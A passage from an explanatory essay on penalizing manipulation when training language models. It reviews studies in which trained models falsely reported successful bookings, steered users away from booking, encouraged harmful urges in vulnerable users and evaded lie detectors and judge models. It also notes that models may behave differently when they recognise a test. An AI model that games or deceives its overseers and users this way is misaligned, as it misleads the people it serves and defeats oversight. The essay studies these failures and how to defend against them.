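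The detector made more mistakes with vulnerable customers. Among replies from open-weight models, it missed 28.6% of the exploitative pitches to customers who were short of money, but 10.4% of those to customers who said money was no issue. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because sympathetic replies also mention the customer's troubles, so they share much of their wording with exploitative ones. They didn't rewrite honest replies to be more emotional, so we can't tell from their results whether the detector would start flagging an honest reply if it were made more emotional.

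### What passing an audit doesn't prove

A classifier that flags 20% of messages at random, or one that never flags anything, would pass a style swap and a conclusion swap, because neither style nor conclusion would affect its flag rate. Both classifiers would fail only the soundness swap, so a developer should never report the other two without it.

An audit can also find no effect because it is too weak to detect one. Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked for this after their model reviewers showed little preference between rewrites in the style of native and non-native English speakers. They told three of the models to put substantial weight on linguistic style and ran the test again. These models gave the native-style version the higher score 2.2 to 6.8 times as often as the other version, so the test could detect a strong bias. A developer could similarly instruct a judge model to treat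 vivid language as suspicious, then check that the audit detects the bias.

Ruling out a small effect takes many pairs. If vividness changes the classifier's decision in 10% of pairs, equally often in each direction, then narrowing the 95% interval to ±2 points requires

0.1 × (1.96 / 0.02)² ≈ 960 pairs

Even then, an average of zero can hide effects that cancel out. A classifier might flag frightening messages too often and funny ones too rarely, or treat vivid arguments fairly except when the conclusion is surprising. The developer has to report each style separately and combine style swaps with conclusion swaps, which requires many more pairs.

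The result also applies only to the features and defects in the audit. Jiang and colleagues trained a detector on three kinds of customer disclosure and tested it on a fourth. Its AUROC was 73.0%, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained on the same amount of data covering all four. A classifier that detects irrelevant appeals to fear could similarly miss irrelevant appeals to guilt. If the audit uses a poor definition of manipulation, a classifier that makes the same mistakes as the definition could also pass.

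Language models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* argues that political tests partly measure how a model adapts to whoever it infers is asking. A judge model could likewise recognize a set of near-identical messages as a test and judge them differently, so it should see one message at a time, mixed with ordinary outputs from training.

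Finally, a model in training earns more reward whenever it gets past the classifier, but the people and models that write swapped pairs are not trying to get past it.

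## What happens when a model is trained against the penalty?

A classifier can pass every audit and still fail in training, because training changes the messages it has to classify. Suppose that 90 of every 100 manipulative replies a model writes are crude and 10 are subtle, and that a classifier catches all of the crude ones and none of the subtle ones. Its hit rate, the share of manipulative replies it catches, is 90%. Developers then subtract a penalty from the model's reward for every flagged reply. Training removes crude manipulation because it now earns less reward, but subtle manipulation still wins approval and isn't penalized. If only the subtle kind survives, the hit rate falls to 0%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. The average manipulation score also falls to 0, so the developers' charts look as if training had removed all manipulation.

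Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, relate this problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Before this training, the score was useful because it detected signs that usually accompanied manipulation in the model's replies. Once reward depends on the score, training favours any convincing reply without the signs, whether it is honest or manipulative in a way the classifier misses. It also penalizes honest replies that show those signs.

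### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, then tried to stop the resulting manipulation (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All of these models are old and small by current standards.

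Other language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model to write more like the top group and less like the bottom one. They repeated this with new conversations, using about 128,000 opening scenarios in four settings.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
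|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Feels a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft, and wants support for it | Encourage the urge |
| Booking | Wants a reservation, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Can't decide whether to try something risky | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks about a political topic | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

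The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training when every user rewarded it. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a hard truth, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users rewarding encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and still gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

The model recognized the vulnerable users from background notes that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but it didn't need such obvious hints. In another version, with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in saying that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. When both kinds of user began with identical messages, the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations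 with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

Manipulation is hard to find when a model targets only vulnerable users. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a developer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user (0.98¹⁰⁰). Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did worse, since training often had no effect on the models' scores. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were the same as before training.

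The simulation is artificial in several ways. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users in the advice setting had a good experience after taking the harmful option. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a small minority of real users who reward bad behaviour would be enough to cause the problem.

### Two attempted remedies

The researchers first mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even at 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. But it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the remedy was working.

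They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this judge, including one that followed a list of principles and one that rated harm on a five-point scale. The version closest to a manipulation penalty moved vetoed conversations to the thumbs-down group instead of discarding them. The judges often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

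In the booking setting, the judge stopped the model from inventing successful bookings, but the model then steered users away from booking. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the work, Carroll (2024) gives the example of a user who wants tickets for an international film festival. The model replies that reading subtitles through several films can be tiring, and suggests trying a shorter film first. The user would discover a false confirmation on arriving at the cinema, but may never become suspicious of this advice.

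The researchers had told the judge that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but the judge still missed much of the steering. In therapy and politics, the judge recognized and removed the worst conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that were left.

Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole. Each detector removes one form of manipulation, but the incentive remains, so another form appears. Carroll also says that every remedy the team tried failed, although the paper itself concludes that the remedies were partly effective.

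Later evidence also supports this, though less directly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most attempts to train models not to produce manipulative outputs have had mixed success or need cumbersome evaluations, and training for truthfulness can backfire by rewarding deception that is harder to detect. *CogManip* found a similar shift, without any training, in a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which tended to choose strategies of emotional control when its instructions added pressure to steer the user.

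El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. They measured five kinds of harmful content, such as misrepresenting a product, in each model's output, and training increased the rate in nine of the ten cases. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell from 7.8% to as low as 5.5%. The gains in persuasiveness carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original's 56% of the time. El and Zou didn't test a penalty, so their results are evidence only of the pressure toward harmful content that a penalty would have to counter.

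### How accurate does the detector have to be?

A more accurate classifier has fewer errors for training to exploit. Cundy and Gleave studied how much accuracy is enough, using a lie detector that reads the numbers a model computes while processing a reply. They counted a reply as a lie only if it contradicted information in the conversation. In their labelled data, a true reply scored 1, a lie the detector caught scored −1, and a lie it missed scored 2.

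If the detector caught a random fraction t of lies, the average value of lying would be

−1 × t + 2 × (1 − t) = 2 − 3t

This is less than 1, the value of telling the truth, whenever t is above a third. By this calculation, a detector that caught half of all lies should have been good enough. But in one training method, where the model wrote its own replies and learned from their scores, the trained model lied in more than 85% of its replies when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. The calculation fails because it treats lies as random, while training moves the model towards the ones that the detector misses.

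The trained models were mostly honest under any of three conditions:

- The detector caught a high share of lies. Cundy and Gleave recommend more than 90%.
- Training strongly penalized the model for moving away from an honest starting model.
- The model learned from a fixed set of replies instead of its own. Fewer than 25% of its replies were then lies at realistic hit rates.

To see why staying close to the starting model helps, consider the idealized training that Shapira and colleagues analyse. It multiplies the odds of one reply over another by

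e^(β × difference in reward)

where β, the training pressure, is smaller when developers keep the model closer to its starting point. An undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth here. If the model begins with one such lie for every 100 true replies, a β of 1 raises this to about 3, and a β of 5 raises it to about 148. The incentive to lie is the same in both cases, but the first model hardly acts on it.

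These conditions may be hard to meet for manipulation. Cundy and Gleave's main model had 8 billion parameters, and they doubt that developers can keep the largest models as close to their starting point. The lies they studied were also easy to define. Google DeepMind's judge would have met the recommended threshold on clear examples of manipulative cues, but it was much less reliable on borderline ones.

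False positives also did harm. In the main experiment, a careful reviewer checked every flagged reply, so honest replies weren't penalized. In a preliminary variant, Cundy and Gleave penalized flagged replies without checking them, as an automatic manipulation penalty would. Deception was again low at hit rates of 80–90%, but it rose once the hit rate passed 90%, where the detector also flagged more honest replies. To catch more than 99% of lies, the detector had to flag more than 10% of honest replies. The researchers suspect that the false positives gave the training process extra information about the detector.

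### What training for persuasion does to accuracy

The penalty competes with a reward for being convincing. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) measured how such a reward affects accuracy. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 models, and the researchers checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims.

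Researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted effect. For the Llama models, this raised the average change in opinion by 2.3 points, from 7.3, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Imitating the most persuasive earlier conversations, by contrast, raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points but did not significantly increase persuasion.

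The difference was larger between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI hasn't disclosed everything it changed between them, so it may not have been training for persuasiveness.

Inaccuracy may be more a by-product of persuasion than a cause of it. The persuasive models made more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. One model that was told to fabricate information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This supports penalizing false claims, because a model could stop making them without losing much influence. Without a penalty, approval training can make a model less accurate even when lying has no particular advantage.

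### The effect on an honest model

So far the penalty has failed by missing manipulation. It can also change how a model tells the truth, as an invented example shows. Overseers accept a surprising truth 35% of the time when a model states it plainly and 70% of the time when it makes the point vividly. The classifier flags 6% of the plain versions and 41% of the vivid ones, the same rates as for sound messages in the smoke-alarm audit. The model could also write a plain but misleading message, which overseers accept 60% of the time and the classifier flags 10% of the time. The average reward is

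acceptance rate − λ × flag rate

| Reply | Accepted | Flagged | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 1 | Reward, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid truth | 70% | 41% | 0.70 | 0.29 | −0.12 |
| Plain truth | 35% | 6% | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Plain, misleading | 60% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

If a model always tells the truth and chooses only how to word it, vivid wording raises acceptance by 0.35 and the penalty by 0.35 × λ. Plain wording therefore scores higher once λ exceeds 1. Training with a λ above 1 leaves the model as honest as before, but overseers accept the truth half as often.

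The penalty has a worse effect on a model that can also mislead. The misleading message scores higher than the vivid truth once λ passes about 0.32, long before the plain truth does, and at λ = 2 it scores higher than both true versions. The model has then stopped telling the truth, but its flag rate has fallen from 41% to 10%, which looks like a reduction in manipulation of about three-quarters.

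Once λ is above 0.32, neither version of the truth is the best choice, however high λ goes. The plain truth beats the misleading message only when λ exceeds 6.25, and by then both have negative rewards. A reply that convinced nobody and never triggered the classifier would score 0 and beat them both.

Nobody seems to have run this experiment with a manipulation penalty, but work on sycophancy provides related evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep a correct answer when a user objected without giving a reason. They then tested whether the models would still correct a wrong answer when given real evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, the training reduced Llama-3.1-8B's unjustified changes by 32.9 percentage points, but it also reduced justified corrections by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note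 and by 48.9 points when it came as the user's own claim.

The same kind of trade-off appeared in three of the four datasets for each of three models. For the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, training didn't even reduce the unjustified changes. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may be why suppressing one often suppresses the other.

The problem may be smaller in models that reason at length. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that sycophancy and self-correction rise and fall together when a model has to cut its reasoning short, but not when it can finish. A model that can finish its reasoning might likewise distinguish vivid writing from manipulation, though the penalty would still discourage both.

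### Repairing the classifier

The most direct fix is to add matched honest examples to the classifier's training data, so that it includes both honest and manipulative versions of vivid, frightening or urgent messages. In the invented example, at λ = 2, the vivid, true message beats the misleading one only if the classifier flags the true message less than 15% of the time, so halving its flag rate from 41% to about 20% isn't enough.

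Balanced examples have helped in training against sycophancy, which can teach a model the equally bad habit of always disagreeing. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes training data that uses each trivia question twice, once with a user who believes a wrong answer and once with a user who believes the right one. The model has to correct the first user and agree with the second. Ma and colleagues also trained models on both kinds of example. For Llama-3.1 on the fact-checking dataset, this kept most of the reduction in unjustified changes without reducing justified corrections. But in 7 of the 16 model-dataset combinations, the two behaviours didn't improve together.

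Matched examples protect only the styles they include. Training will also change how the model writes, so developers would have to keep collecting new examples, including honest ones, from its latest replies. Somebody who knows the facts would have to label these examples, or the classifier would learn the overseers' mistakes.

### Penalizing only what a program can check

Developers could instead penalize only faults that a program can verify, such as an invented deadline or a misquoted study, and leave vivid language unpenalized. A model could then avoid the penalty mainly by not committing the fault, which is what developers want. In their conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues told models to use only accurate arguments. This reduced the models' influence much more when they argued for conspiracy theories than when they argued against them.

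In the booking experiment, a program with access to the tool's log could catch every false confirmation, but the model would still have the same reason to talk users out of booking. A remark such as "Subtitles can be tiring" isn't false, so this check would miss it. Shapira and colleagues' penalty for agreement has a related limit, because it applies only when the user's belief is false, so somebody has to know that the belief is false.

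### Keeping a second classifier out of training

Cundy and Gleave recommend additional monitoring that isn't used in training, to check whether the model has adapted to the detector. For manipulation, this would mean a second classifier that never affects the reward. If the training classifier's flag rate fell from 30% to 5% while the second classifier's fell only from 30% to 25%, the model would probably have adapted to the training classifier without becoming much less manipulative.

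The second classifier needs to make different mistakes from the first. If both learn from the same labels, they will probably miss the same subtle manipulation, and their scores will fall together. A developer who runs training twenty times and keeps the model with the best score on the second classifier is also optimizing against it, only more slowly.

A test can miss manipulation even if it played no part in training, as the standard tests did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. Those tests missed the harm because they didn't reproduce the situations in which the models had learned to manipulate people. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting flagged replies from the training conversations and designing tests specifically for this problem. In the therapy setting, a useful test would compare how the model treats vulnerable users with how it treats everyone else.

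### Is an imperfect penalty better than none?

A developer who rejects an imperfect penalty still has to train on something, and training on approval alone rewards any manipulation that wins approval. Imperfect penalties have also done some good. In the courtroom experiment by Wei and colleagues, the penalty cut the use of forbidden strategies by a little over half. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which subtracting a signal of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy. Even the judges that Williams and colleagues tried often reduced the harm.

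The manipulation that remains may also do less damage. If a model talks someone out of going to a film festival, they lose an evening, while a person relying on a hotel reservation the model made up may have nowhere to sleep. But people discover made-up reservations and complain, which gives developers a chance to fix the model.

The invented figures can show when the penalty is worth having. Suppose the options also include a vivid falsehood that overseers accept 80% of the time and the classifier flags 78% of the time, its rate for vivid, defective messages in the audit. With no penalty, this falsehood earns the most reward. The vivid truth earns the most only if λ is between about 0.27 and 0.32, a range that developers would be unlikely to find. If they first improve the classifier so that it flags only 6% of vivid truths, the range widens to between about 0.14 and 11.7.

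Without the repair, a λ of 2 makes the plain, misleading message the winner. On topics where the model would otherwise have used the vivid falsehood, the penalty reduces the share of overseers it misleads from 80% to 60%. On topics where no vivid falsehood was available and the vivid truth would have won, it raises that share from 0% to 60%. The penalty therefore misleads fewer people overall only if the vivid falsehood would have won on more than three-quarters of topics:

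20 × p > 60 × (1 − p), so p > 0.75

Wei and colleagues' courtroom may have met this condition, since fabrication became so common there without a penalty. A model that answers most medical questions honestly probably wouldn't meet it.
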